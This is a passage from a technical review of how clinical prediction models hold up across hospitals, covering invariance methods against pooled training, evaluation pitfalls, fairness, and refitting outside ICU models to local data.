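Londschien and colleagues knew of no explanation for this pattern. They found no clear trade-off of this kind in boosted trees, where they varied the number and depth of the trees.

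### When some hospitals are harder to predict

Anchor regression aims to limit the worst error, so it might seem natural to choose the γ with the smallest worst-case error among the held-out hospitals. Londschien and colleagues advise caution because the databases differ more in how predictable their patients are than in how much any method improves the predictions. The worst-case error may then come from the same difficult hospital at every setting. Suppose two held-out hospitals give these squared errors:

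| | Easy hospital | Hard hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable error | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Setting 1 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| Setting 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Selecting by worst-case error favors setting 2, whose error is 0.02 lower than setting 1's in the hard hospital but 0.20 higher in the easy one. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an alternative called regret, which is the error minus the lowest error achievable in that environment. The largest regret is 0.10 for setting 1 and 0.30 for setting 2, so selecting by regret favors setting 1.

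Regret is harder to use with hospital records. A developer has to estimate the lowest achievable error from each hospital's own patients, which is unreliable when few of them have the outcome. The best local model may also rely on local habits. In hospital A of the earlier example, a model that uses test ordering reaches an error of 0.2, so the stable rule has a regret of 0.8 there even though the rule's relation to the outcome is the same in every hospital. For most clinical projects, it is simpler to tune on the average error across held-out hospitals and report the error at the worst hospital separately.

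### Ranking and calibration

The tuning measure also matters. Londschien and colleagues tuned their binary classifiers on the log-likelihood, which penalizes poor calibration, rather than on the AuPRC. Like the AUROC, the AuPRC depends only on how the predictions are ranked.

The log-likelihood alone does not show whether the ranking or the calibration has gone wrong. The evaluation on each held-out hospital should therefore also include the AUROC, the calibration slope, and a comparison of the average predicted risk with the observed rate. In the eICU transfers that Singh and colleagues studied, the AUROC alone would have missed most of the problem.

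### A fair opponent and enough repetitions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that pooled training beat the best earlier published results on four image sets when it used a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Earlier comparisons had often given pooled training a weaker setup. In clinical work, a fair baseline needs the same predictors as the method it is compared with, the same number of trial settings and an equally good form of ordinary regularization. The baseline in the kidney failure study by Knight and colleagues lacked equally good regularization.

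Chance in training can also change which method performs better. Zaveri trained each chosen model with five random seeds. In 11 of 14 test environments, his rule beat the simpler choice with some seeds and lost with others. To account for this kind of variation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, including the search for settings. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) repeated their search five times in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*.

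More seeds do not make up for a lack of hospitals, since five seeds at each of 14 hospitals give 70 results from only 14 hospitals. An interval for performance in new hospitals has to reflect the variation between hospitals, for instance by resampling whole hospitals. Studies should also report the individual results. Zaveri's average change of 0.097 points, for example, included a gain of 2.7 points in one environment and a loss of 4.3 in another.

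### What oracle models reveal

If a stability method and pooled training do equally well in a test hospital, the method may have failed, or there may have been nothing to improve. Oracle models help distinguish these two cases. These comparison models train on data from the test environment, but not on the patients used for the final score. One kind trains only on the test environment, and the other trains on all environments together.

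Zhang and colleagues used both. They trained models for death in hospital on eICU patients from three US regions and tested them in the South. They also trained models to detect pneumonia on American chest X-rays and tested them on images from a hospital abroad. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | Death in hospital | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Other environments (pooled training) | 0.879 | 0.718 |
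| Test environment only | 0.852 | 0.841 |
| All environments | 0.878 | 0.812 |

For pneumonia, local images clearly helped. For death in hospital, pooled training matched or beat both oracle models, so a stability method had almost no room to improve the ranking. A tie between methods in the South is therefore weak evidence about whether they work. The pooled model may still rely on spurious relationships that also held in the South.

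A stability method can't always match an oracle either, because the oracle's advantage may come from local habits, as with the error of 0.2 in hospital A. Poor performance by a test-only oracle is also ambiguous, since it may have been trained on too few patients.

### The search for unusual hospitals in eICU

The South may have been a poor choice of test environment. Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, searched eICU for hospitals where the shift was large. They used 29,082 patients from 127 hospitals with at least 50 patients each, and predicted in-hospital death from the first 48 hours of data.

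They left out each hospital in turn, trained a neural network on the others and subtracted its AUROC in the omitted hospital from its AUROC on new patients in the training hospitals. The fifth of hospitals with the largest losses became candidates. Of these, the larger ones served as the test set (12 hospitals) and the others as the validation set. Spathis and Hyland then compared pooled training with the two oracle models. Because the test-only oracle had just 1,525 training patients, compared with 17,962 for pooled training, they repeated the comparison with about 1,525 patients for every model, and again with a much smaller network:

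| Training data | All available patients | Equal numbers | Equal numbers, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals (pooled training) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Test hospitals only | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| All hospitals | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Access to data from the supposedly unusual hospitals did not significantly improve predictions. Averaged over runs with different random seeds, the test-only oracle scored lowest, at 0.58, compared with 0.62 for pooled training.

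The search may have found mostly hospitals that scored low by chance. Nearly all the candidates had between 100 and 400 patients. In a hospital with 200 patients and 22 deaths, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.05 even if every patient is in the test set. If 127 such hospitals all had the same true AUROC, the measured AUROCs of the lowest fifth would still average about 0.07 below it. Spathis and Hyland suggest comparing the observed spread with a simulation in which all hospitals have the same expected performance.

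The 95% intervals, about 0.15 wide, were too wide to rule out a modest benefit from local data. Spathis and Hyland also point out that the relation between routine measurements and death may differ little between American ICUs. They expected larger shifts for length of stay, which depends more on how a hospital operates.

### What a reviewer can check

Several signs of a faulty evaluation are visible in a paper's methods and tables:

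- **The source of the settings is missing.** The paper gives the final λ or γ but not the patients used to choose it, or the test hospital also decided when training stopped.
- **The chosen penalty is close to zero.** The model is then almost the same as pooled training, and any gain probably has another cause.
- **The researchers picked the test hospital for its large loss.** Part of that loss may be chance and would shrink with new patients, whichever method they used.
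- **The intervals come from redrawing patients in one test hospital.** They describe the uncertainty for that hospital and not for the next one.
- **The most accurate models at home are also the most accurate in the test environment.** Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a strong correlation of this kind means the test contains no harmful change in spurious relationships, so it cannot show the benefit of removing them.
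- **The paper reports only an average over all test patients.** In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), that same correlation sometimes resulted from mixing different kinds of test cases, which hid groups where models that were more accurate at home did worse.

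## What comparisons on medical data have found

Researchers have compared these methods with pooled training on ICU records, chest X-rays, cancer trials and readmission data. Pooled training has usually done about as well, and no stability method has consistently performed best. The comparisons from 2021 and 2022 are old for machine learning, but they tested several methods under the same conditions, which not every newer paper does.

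### New regions, years and databases

Zhang and colleagues ran the first such comparison on ICU data in 2021, testing pooled training against seven other methods. The tasks included the two from their oracle comparison, predicting death in hospital in the South and detecting pneumonia in X-rays from abroad. The eICU data covered the first 48 hours for 30,680 patients. The X-ray data comprised 441,224 training images from two collections and 99,934 test images, and a third task was to predict eight diagnoses from them together. These are the AUROCs:

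| Method | Death in hospital | Eight X-ray diagnoses | Pneumonia alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| IRM | 0.870 | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| V-REx | 0.873 | 0.846 | 0.719 |
| RVP | 0.866 | 0.847 | 0.727 |
| IGA | 0.873 | 0.794 | 0.639 |
| CORAL | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| MLDG | 0.876 | 0.803 | 0.600 |

RVP replaces the variance in V-REx with the standard deviation. IGA aligns the gradients of the loss across environments, and MLDG trains the model so that what it learns from some environments also helps in another.

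The oracle models showed that the South differed too little from the training regions for the eICU results to be very informative about the methods. When Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty weights, the AUROC in the South fell.

The X-ray tasks left room for improvement. CORAL beat pooled training by 0.038 on pneumonia, but pooled training's results had a standard deviation of 0.053 over five repetitions. CORAL did slightly worse than pooled training on the eight diagnoses. IGA and MLDG did clearly worse than pooled training on both X-ray tasks.

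Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used time periods rather than places as environments. They divided MIMIC-IV patients into four three-year groups, trained on 2008–2016 and tested on 2017–2019. The models predicted death, sepsis, mechanical ventilation or a long stay four hours after ICU admission. Performance fell most for sepsis, where AUROC dropped by 0.090 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101) when models trained on 2008–2010 were tested on patients from 2017–2019.

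Training on all years up to 2016 raised the AUROC by as much as 0.049 over training on 2008–2010 alone. The resulting models still had AUROCs up to 0.071 lower than models trained on patients from 2017–2019. IRM, GroupDRO and three methods that match distributions did not close this gap. Some were significantly better than pooled training and others significantly worse, but the differences were small. Giving the matching methods up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without their outcomes, did not improve the results.

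Guo and colleagues translated the sepsis results into 100 new ICU patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alarm at a predicted risk of 10%:

| Model, used in 2017–2019 | Missed cases of sepsis | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| Pooled training, 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| Adversarial training, 2008–2016 plus 1,500 newer patients without outcomes | 3 | 28 |
| Pooled training, 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

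Six more years of data prevented two missed cases and three false alarms. Adversarial training on top of that prevented one more false alarm.

Transferring a model between countries is a harder test. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, used 311,400 ICU stays from eICU, MIMIC-IV, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb to predict death in the ICU, acute kidney injury and sepsis. A model trained on one database could lose up to 0.21 in AUROC on another. A model trained on three databases together often did about as well on the fourth as the best single-database model, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a developer can't know in advance which single database will transfer best. However, the pooled models frequently overestimated risk in the new database.

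Rockenschaub and colleagues then trained five stability methods on the same three databases and tested them on the fourth. Averaging their results over the four test databases gives these changes in AUROC relative to pooled training:

| Method | Death in the ICU | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | +0.007 | +0.003 | −0.006 |
| CORAL | −0.002 | −0.017 | −0.002 |
| MLDG | +0.003 | −0.022 | −0.010 |
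| V-REx | −0.004 | −0.055 | −0.056 |
| Fishr | −0.074 | −0.104 | −0.157 |

GroupDRO was the safest choice. At a lenient threshold of p < 0.1, it was significantly better than pooled training in two of twelve comparisons and never significantly worse. V-REx produced the largest gain, raising the AUROC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the AUROC for the same outcome by 0.054 to 0.148 in the other three databases. A developer without outcome data from the target hospital could not have known which of these results to expect.

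### New kinds of patients

A model can also perform worse in a familiar hospital on kinds of patients it wasn't trained on. In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found that well-tuned boosted trees lost 5.94 percentage points when predicting readmission for patients from new admission sources. To predict death in hospital, they trained on ICU patients without Medicare or Medicaid, the American public insurance programs, and tested on patients with either. The loss was 6.30 points. With a similar split by insurance, predictions of ICU length of stay lost 3.39 points.

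These losses are partly due to using accuracy as the measure. Medicare patients are older, and older ICU patients die more often. Outcomes are harder to predict when deaths and survivals are closer to evenly split, so accuracy can fall even if every predicted risk is correct.

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 kinds of model on 15 tasks, about half of them medical. The models included the stability methods IRM, V-REx, CORAL, GroupDRO and adversarial training, but none consistently beat boosted trees. The stability methods tended to have a smaller performance gap between patients from the training environments and patients from new ones, but only because they did worse on the first group.

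Two features of the design work against the stability methods. These methods were used to train neural networks, while the best baselines were tree models, so the comparison mixes the effects of the penalty and the model type. Gardner and colleagues also tuned every model on patients from the training environments, which favors a weak penalty. Where a task had no obvious split, however, they chose the one on which the trees' performance dropped most, and the trees were still competitive.

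*Evaluating Domain Generalization for Survival Analysis in Clinical Studies* (Pfisterer, Harbron and colleagues, 2022) looked at survival in lymphoma and lung cancer. It scored models by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model assigns the higher risk to the one who dies first. Random guessing gives a C-index of 0.5.

| Training patients → test patients | Pooled training | Best stability method | Stability method chosen without test data |
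|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma: clinical trials → routine care | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Lung cancer: squamous → non-squamous | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Lung cancer: some treatments → others | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Lymphoma: up to 60 years → over 60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Lymphoma: lower risk → high risk | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The middle column shows whichever of several methods scored best on the test patients, and even then it led in only two of five cases. The last column is closer to what a developer would get. There the lead in the squamous case shrinks to 0.01, and the method trails by 0.03 to 0.05 in all three lymphoma cases. The pooled column is also slightly inflated, since it shows the better of two standard survival models.

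All these models used only five predictors, which earlier researchers had selected for established prognostic scores. Such a model has little opportunity to learn patterns specific to one hospital, and the absolute losses on new patients were small.

Pfisterer and colleagues also increased the shift by removing lung cancer trials from the training data two at a time while keeping the test patients the same. The C-index fell by 0.07 for pooled training and by 0.04 for the stability methods. This fits the idea that the stability methods help when the target is far from the training data, although removing trials also leaves fewer patients and fewer environments to learn from.

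### Artificial shortcuts and an intermediate hospital

Researchers can rarely tell which relationships in real data are spurious, so Zhang and colleagues also created some. They gave the eICU models an extra yes-or-no predictor that agreed with the outcome in most training patients but in only 10% of patients in the South. A good method should ignore this predictor and score about 0.87 to 0.88, as pooled training did without it.

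They chose settings in two ways. One used held-out patients from the training regions. The other used patients from hospitals with no recorded region, in whom the planted predictor agreed with the outcome exactly half the time and was therefore useless. The table gives the AUROC in the South, with the best of the seven stability methods in each case:

| Agreement in the three training regions | Pooled, tuned on training regions | Best other method | Pooled, tuned on intermediate patients | Best other method |
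|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 90%, 80% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 80%, 70%, 60% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 60%, 50%, 40% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

In the first row, the planted predictor is so reliable in training that pooled training depends on it and does worse than chance in the South. The stability methods raise AUROC by at most 0.095 and still do worse than chance. Tuning pooled training on the intermediate patients raises its AUROC by 0.373, about four times the largest gain from a stability method. Models that rely on the planted predictor do poorly on those patients, so the search picks settings that make the model rely on it less.

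A developer would seldom have a hospital like the one Zhang and colleagues built to lie between the training regions and the South, because in practice nobody knows which hospital has that property for which predictor. Still, the result suggests that a developer whose data include a hospital with different testing or treatment habits from the rest might do better to use that hospital's data for tuning than to add them to the training set.

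In the last row, the planted predictor is useless on average across the training regions, so pooled training does not rely on it even without a penalty, and adding one barely improves the results.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered a real predictor, body weight at admission, by adding noise that depended on the outcome. When they made this dependence vary more across the three training regions, pooled training improved from 0.388 to 0.556 and the best stability method improved from 0.440 to 0.655, widening its lead. But when the noise was more strongly associated with the outcome, no method tuned on the training regions exceeded 0.281.

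### Favorable results from 2026

Several newer papers report clear gains, including a 0.048 increase in AUROC with EmBER in sepsis. Anchor methods produced smaller gains, mostly 1% to 3% on the measures used.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, combined two penalties: adversarial training and a term that penalizes differences between the best final predictors for each hospital, in the spirit of IRM. They trained on three hospital systems and tested on a fourth, predicting death, readmission and acute deterioration:

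| Measure at the fourth hospital system | Ordinary training | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| AuPRC | 0.361 | 0.392 |
| Calibration error | 0.055 | 0.039 |

The AUROC was 0.834 with only the adversarial term and 0.831 with only the other term. Accuracy in the training hospitals did not fall.

These results would be good if other researchers could check them, but the paper does not name the hospital systems or give the number of patients, the outcome rates or any measure of uncertainty. It combines the three outcomes into one figure, does not explain how Zhang and Li chose the penalty weights, and includes no other invariance method for comparison. With only one held-out hospital system, it is also impossible to tell how much the gain varies between systems.

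The missing outcome rates also make it harder to judge whether the method would work as well at other hospitals. A simple classifier could identify a patient's hospital from the features 72.1% of the time after ordinary training but only 39.7% of the time with both penalties. Removing that much information about the hospital should make outcome predictions less accurate if outcome rates differ widely between hospitals. Since the predictions stayed accurate, the rates may have been similar, and the method might do worse where they are not.

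*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is much better documented. It addresses differences in which patients each study enrolls. If one study enrolls older people with Alzheimer's disease and younger people without it, age looks like evidence of disease, and so does any brain measurement that changes with age. The method estimates each patient's hidden disease state. It then finds the direction in the data along which patients in the same state differ most between data sets, and subtracts the evidence for disease along that direction.

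They predicted death in hospital from 48 hours of data, training on eICU and testing on 9,922 patients in MIMIC-IV, and then the reverse, with 22,982 test patients from 57 eICU hospitals. They calculated the AUROC within each hospital and averaged the results:

| Method | eICU → MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV → eICU |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | 0.818 | 0.812 |
| Pooled training, same network as DISCERN | 0.782 | 0.777 |
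| Pooled training, data types combined early | 0.808 | 0.783 |
| Pooled training, data types combined late | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| Training in the style of SWAD | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| GroupDRO | 0.810 | 0.778 |
| V-REx | 0.804 | 0.778 |
| CORAL | 0.805 | 0.774 |

DISCERN's headline gains of 0.036 and 0.035 are over pooled training with the same network. This is the right comparison for judging what the method adds to that network, and removing the subtraction step loses most of the gain. But pooled training did better with other networks, and DISCERN's gains over the best of those versions are 0.010 and 0.020. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and does not compare environments, matched DISCERN on MIMIC-IV.

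In 2026, as in the older studies, GroupDRO, V-REx and CORAL did not clearly improve on pooled training. All three were within 0.01 of the version that combines the data types early.

Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest that DISCERN's gain on ICU data may have come from something other than the mechanism in the theory. When the researchers supplied the true underlying variables and reversed the enrollment pattern, the subtraction raised the AUROC for the hidden disease state from 0.043 to 0.883, but the AUROC for the recorded outcome rose only from 0.779 to 0.780. When the network had to learn the variables from raw measurements, as it does with hospital data, it did not recover the disease state (AUROC 0.118).

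Zhu and colleagues call the clinical results exploratory, partly because they had looked at some of the test patients during earlier development. Each result averages three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 between runs. On Alzheimer's disease data, an earlier version of the method scored 0.711, lower than pooled training at 0.738.

### Stability and fairness

A model that ignores local habits might plausibly also treat groups of patients more equally. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing eICU patients until sex and death were strongly linked. In the Midwest, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the remaining women had died. In the South, where they tested the models, the figures were 10% and 50%.

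Ignoring this link would make a model both fairer and more accurate in the South, but no method improved on both counts. Without patients' sex as an input, pooled training had an AUROC of 0.766 and the best other method had 0.782, a difference within the variation between repetitions. A few methods had a smaller gap between men and women in the share of deaths they correctly predicted, but these models were generally less accurate overall.

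Adding each patient's sex as an input lowered the AUROC of pooled training to 0.652 and widened the gap between men and women. The stability methods did not prevent this, even though the link between sex and death differed between the training regions.

Other designs may still improve fairness. The environments here were regions, so the methods never compared men with women. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies with more encouraging results used the demographic groups themselves as environments, or created the bias by changing outcomes instead of removing patients. They also doubt that equal error rates are the right goal in medicine, where the outcome is often a diagnosis.

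*Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (Lu and Xu, 2026) describes a method that adds artificial patients to the training data and aligns their features with those of real patients. Lu and Xu used the diabetes readmission data, training on one racial group at a time and testing on three others. They report that their method reduced two measures of unequal treatment by more than 25% on average compared with rival methods.

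Lu and Xu's comparison with five rival methods is not credible as it stands, because 57 of the rivals' 60 AUROCs are below 0.5. Scores so consistently worse than chance suggest a mistake in the setup of the rival methods. Lu and Xu's method improves on their own plain baseline by about 0.02 on average, with gains ranging from zero to 0.06.

The fairness measures are also hard to interpret because they depend on a fixed 50% threshold for flagging patients. With Asian patients as the training group, the plain baseline correctly classified only 11% of patients in the other groups, and the full method correctly classified 42% to 47%. Most patients do not return within 30 days, so a model that flagged nobody would have been more accurate than either. A model that flags nearly everyone treats all groups alike without being fair in any useful sense.

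### Why pooled training is hard to beat

Weak shifts explain the eICU results but not the others. Pneumonia models trained elsewhere scored 0.123 lower than a model trained on local X-rays. For kidney injury in HiRID, pooled training reached 0.683, while a model trained on HiRID itself reached 0.826. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, Pfisterer and colleagues cite a fall in accuracy from 93.2% in the training hospitals to 70.3% in new ones. Zhang and colleagues cite an early benchmark on the same collection in which two stability methods did more than 10 percentage points worse than pooled training. Slavutsky and Blei's model beat pooled training there, however, so results on Camelyon17 may depend on the approach.

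The number of environments is a more serious concern. Zhang and colleagues trained on three regions or two X-ray collections, Guo and colleagues on three periods, and Rockenschaub and colleagues on three databases. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM with three environments can rule out at most two unstable features, and hospital records surely contain more. The survival study offers some support for the idea that too few environments limit gains, since the two cases with gains had six and eight training groups and the others had four or fewer. But those two cases also had by far the most patients, which may explain the gains instead.

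More hospitals would help pooled training as well. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that eICU, with 208 hospitals, is an extreme example, because almost every test hospital resembles at least one training hospital. They wonder whether methods designed to learn stable predictors help most at some intermediate number of hospitals.

Poor tuning explains part of these disappointing results. In the survival study, choosing a method without data from the test patients lowered performance by up to 0.05, and TableShift's procedure tended to select weak penalties. But better tuning would probably not have changed the overall result. When Guo and colleagues found that their tuning had selected weak penalties, they tried stronger ones and saw no improvement. In the survival study, the methods did better in only two of five cases even when test data guided the choice.

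Differences in how hospitals measure variables and define outcomes are harder to dismiss. Kidney injury affected 18.6% of stays in the Amsterdam data and 41.7% in MIMIC-IV. In one X-ray collection, 1.3% of images had pneumonia labels, compared with 7.4% in another. These gaps partly reflect differences between patients, but probably also differences in how hospitals record data. If the target hospital defines the outcome differently, a relationship that was stable across all the training hospitals can still fail there, and comparing the training hospitals would not reveal this. Across the TableShift tasks, the loss of accuracy was closely related to the change in the outcome rate (a correlation of about 0.7), and methods designed for that kind of change did not eliminate the loss.

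Pooled training is also a stronger baseline than its simplicity suggests. When a predictor's link to the outcome reverses between training hospitals, the opposing links largely cancel in the pooled data, as in the last row of the planted-predictor experiment. A penalty can improve on pooled training only if the link looks useful on average, varies enough between the training hospitals to be detected, and changes further in the target hospital. Artificial experiments are designed to meet these conditions, but real data may meet them only occasionally, which would explain why the gains are scattered and no method achieves them consistently.

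This explanation is the most plausible, but the studies do not establish it. None of them varied the number of training hospitals while keeping the number of patients fixed, which would separate the benefit of more environments from that of more data.

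## When data from the target hospital are worth more than invariance

The methods so far assume that the target hospital supplies no outcomes. Many hospitals have records of past patients, and they can use an outside model unchanged, refit it on those patients, or train their own. The best choice depends on how many past patients the hospital has, how much it differs from the training hospitals, and which outcome it wants to predict.

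### Three regimes

Londschien and colleagues compared these options in their nine ICU databases. They trained local models on random groups of patients from each target database, and refitted a model trained on the other databases to the same groups. They then plotted the median score on separate test patients against the number of local patients. The outside model without refitting appears as a flat line because it needs no local patients.

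The curves cross at three points:

- Where the refitted model overtakes the flat line, local patients become useful. With fewer patients, the hospital should use the outside model unchanged.
- Where the local model overtakes the flat line, it matches the outside model. The number of patients at this point is the value of the outside data.
- Where the local model overtakes the refitted one, the outside data no longer help.

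These points indicate when to use the outside model alone, when to refit it and when to train a local model. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) had already hypothesized that a local ICU model would start out worse than a transferred one and overtake it once it had data from enough patients.

### Two ways to refit a model

For linear models, Londschien and colleagues shrink the local coefficients towards the outside model. They choose the coefficients b that minimize

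Σ (y − xb)² + α · ‖b − b_outside‖²

The sum runs over local patients only, so the hospital needs the outside coefficients but none of the outside records. Increasing α keeps the model closer to the outside one and reduces the influence of the local data.

With a single predictor of variance 1 and n local patients, the solution is approximately

b = (n · b_local + α · b_outside) / (n + α)

The outside model therefore counts like α extra patients. Suppose the true coefficient is 1.1 in the target hospital and 1.0 in the outside model, and the noise in the outcome has variance 1. The best α is the noise variance divided by the squared difference between the coefficients, which is 1/0.1² = 100. The table shows the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise:

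| Local patients | Outside model as it is | Local model | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

The refitted outside model does as well here as a local model with 100 additional patients. This benefit is large for a hospital with 25 patients and negligible for one with 1,000.

Refitting performs best in every row only because the example uses the optimal α. A real hospital has to estimate α from the same few patients, usually by cross-validation, and a poor choice can make the refitted model worse than the original. This is why a hospital should sometimes use the outside model unchanged.

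For boosted trees, the refitting method keeps every split and changes only the values in the leaves. It sends the local patients down each tree in turn, calculates the leaf values that suit them best, and mixes these with the old values:

new leaf value = d · old value + (1 − d) · local value

If a leaf's old value is 0.10, the estimate from local patients is 0.04 and d is 0.6, the new value is 0.076. A leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old value. Estimating leaf values takes fewer patients than finding good splits, but the splits from other hospitals limit the model's performance, so a local model eventually outperforms it as local data accumulate. The same d applies to every leaf, so a leaf with three local patients moves the same fraction of the way towards its local value as a leaf with 3,000.

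A comparable method for neural networks, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) combined it with replay, in which the model also trains on some records from earlier hospitals. The combination did better than either method alone on most types of task, but it requires those hospitals to share patient data.

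### What the outside data were worth

For five of the six core databases, the outside data were worth about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and the task, and added nothing once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. Results for the sixth, Salzburg, were closer to those for Northwestern. At the Chinese children's hospital, the outside data were worth only about 100 patients for predicting lactate or creatinine.

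The upper figures are less certain than the lower ones. Only 8,946 patients in the Amsterdam database and 11,719 in HiRID had usable data for the creatinine task, including the test patients, so crossing points that would need more patients than were available come from extending the fitted curves.

Bohlen and colleagues found that outside data stopped helping at much smaller local sample sizes when predicting death in the Dresden ICU. They compared models trained on Dresden patients alone with models trained on the same patients plus 55,832 from MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset. The Boston data stopped helping at about 500 Dresden patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for a model that adds up one curve per predictor, and 4,250 for boosted trees. More flexible models need more data, so they continue to benefit from outside patients at larger local sample sizes.

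Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they combined the data. Bohlen and colleagues pooled the patients, so 500 Dresden patients made up less than 1% of the training set and had little influence. Refitting would give them more influence. Bohlen and colleagues also used one outside hospital, while Londschien and colleagues used at least five databases. A hospital should therefore not treat 500 or 1,500 as a universal threshold.

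### The outcome matters as well

Some outcomes depend mainly on how ill patients are, and others on how a hospital works. Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, compared all three options for two neural networks developed on MIMIC-IV. One predicts death in the ICU, and the other predicts discharge within 48 hours. These are the AUROCs:

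| Outcome and database | As it is | Refitted | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.974 | 0.963 |
| Death, eICU | 0.834 | 0.955 | About 0.95, but 0.77 in one of four runs |
| Death, HiRID | 0.868 | 0.986 | About 0.97, but 0.71 in one of four runs |
| Discharge, Amsterdam | 0.651 | 0.815 | 0.823 |
| Discharge, eICU | 0.552 | 0.698 | 0.716 |
| Discharge, HiRID | 0.570 | 0.734 | 0.759 |

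For predicting death, refitting gave the best results, mostly because local training occasionally failed; when it worked, the local model was nearly as good. For predicting discharge, the outside model offered no clear benefit. Local training's small lead in the table is unreliable because it shrank or reversed when Pardo and colleagues accounted for repeated predictions from the same stay. They attribute the poor transfer to bed availability and unit policy, which influence when patients leave.

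The mortality figures look high because the network used data from the final 48 hours of each stay, when dying patients are easy to tell from those about to go home. The jump from 0.489 to 0.974 in Amsterdam also overstates the benefit of new weights. The unchanged model used input scaling from Boston, while the refitted models used scaling from local data, and the study did not test local scaling without refitting.

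The refitted mortality models predicted risks that were far too moderate, with calibration slopes of 2.78 to 3.53. A hospital that acts on a risk threshold therefore needs to recalibrate the model after refitting it.

### A hospital with 500 past patients and one with 30,000

Suppose an adult ICU wants to predict death and has data on 500 past patients, 40 of whom died. If the ICU resembles those in the core databases, a model trained on data from several other hospitals would predict better than one trained only on these 500 patients, so the ICU should start from the outside model.

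The target hospital should first run that model on its own patients. With 40 deaths, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is precise enough to detect a failure like the one in Amsterdam but not to show whether refitting raises the AUROC by 0.02. The observed mortality of 8% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so the hospital can also correct a model that predicts an average risk of 15%.

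Beyond that correction, any refitting should stay close to the outside model. The hospital can choose α by cross-validation on the log-likelihood and keep the original coefficients unless refitting gives a consistent improvement. Given the results from Dresden, a logistic regression with a few predictors is a useful check. If this small model clearly beats the outside one, the hospital should look for differences in units, definitions or patients.

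A children's hospital with 500 past patients, by contrast, has about five times as many as it would need to match the adult data for lactate or creatinine. It should therefore train on its own data and use a refitted model only if that model does better in cross-validation.

A hospital with 30,000 past patients is in the range where outside data stop helping, and it can plot the curves itself. It could set aside the most recent 6,000 patients for testing and train on groups of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on from the earlier ones. Testing on recent patients is closer to how the hospital will use the model than testing on a random sample. At a mortality of 8%, the test set would contain about 480 deaths, so an AUROC near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.012. A comparison of two models on the same patients would be even more precise.

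A hospital with 30,000 patients should expect a local model to match a refitted one when the outcome is common. For discharge or length of stay, local training is the sensible default even with fewer patients. The same expectation doesn't hold for rare outcomes, because a complication that affects 0.5% of patients gives only 150 cases among 30,000.

### More data and larger models

Another strategy is to train one large model on so many hospitals that few new ones differ much from the training data. Rockenschaub and colleagues had found that pooling several databases often worked about as well as using the best single one. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (2026, first posted as a preview in 2025), Burger, Chopard and colleagues present ICareFM, a large model trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks. They trained it on 650,000 ICU stays in the United States, Europe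 and China, with more than a billion measurements. It learns from the records themselves to predict when clinical events will occur, so it needs no separate labels for each task. They report that it did better than conventional models and earlier foundation models, including in unseen hospitals.

According to Londschien and colleagues, ICareFM follows a "square-root" rule, in which quadrupling the outside data improves predictions about as much as doubling the local data. The number of local patients that the outside data are worth therefore grows with the square root of the number of outside patients. If 400,000 outside patients are worth 5,000 local ones, 1.6 million are worth 10,000, and matching 30,000 local patients would take 14.4 million. They add that ICareFM, without local data, was worth several thousand local patients, similar to their own much simpler models.

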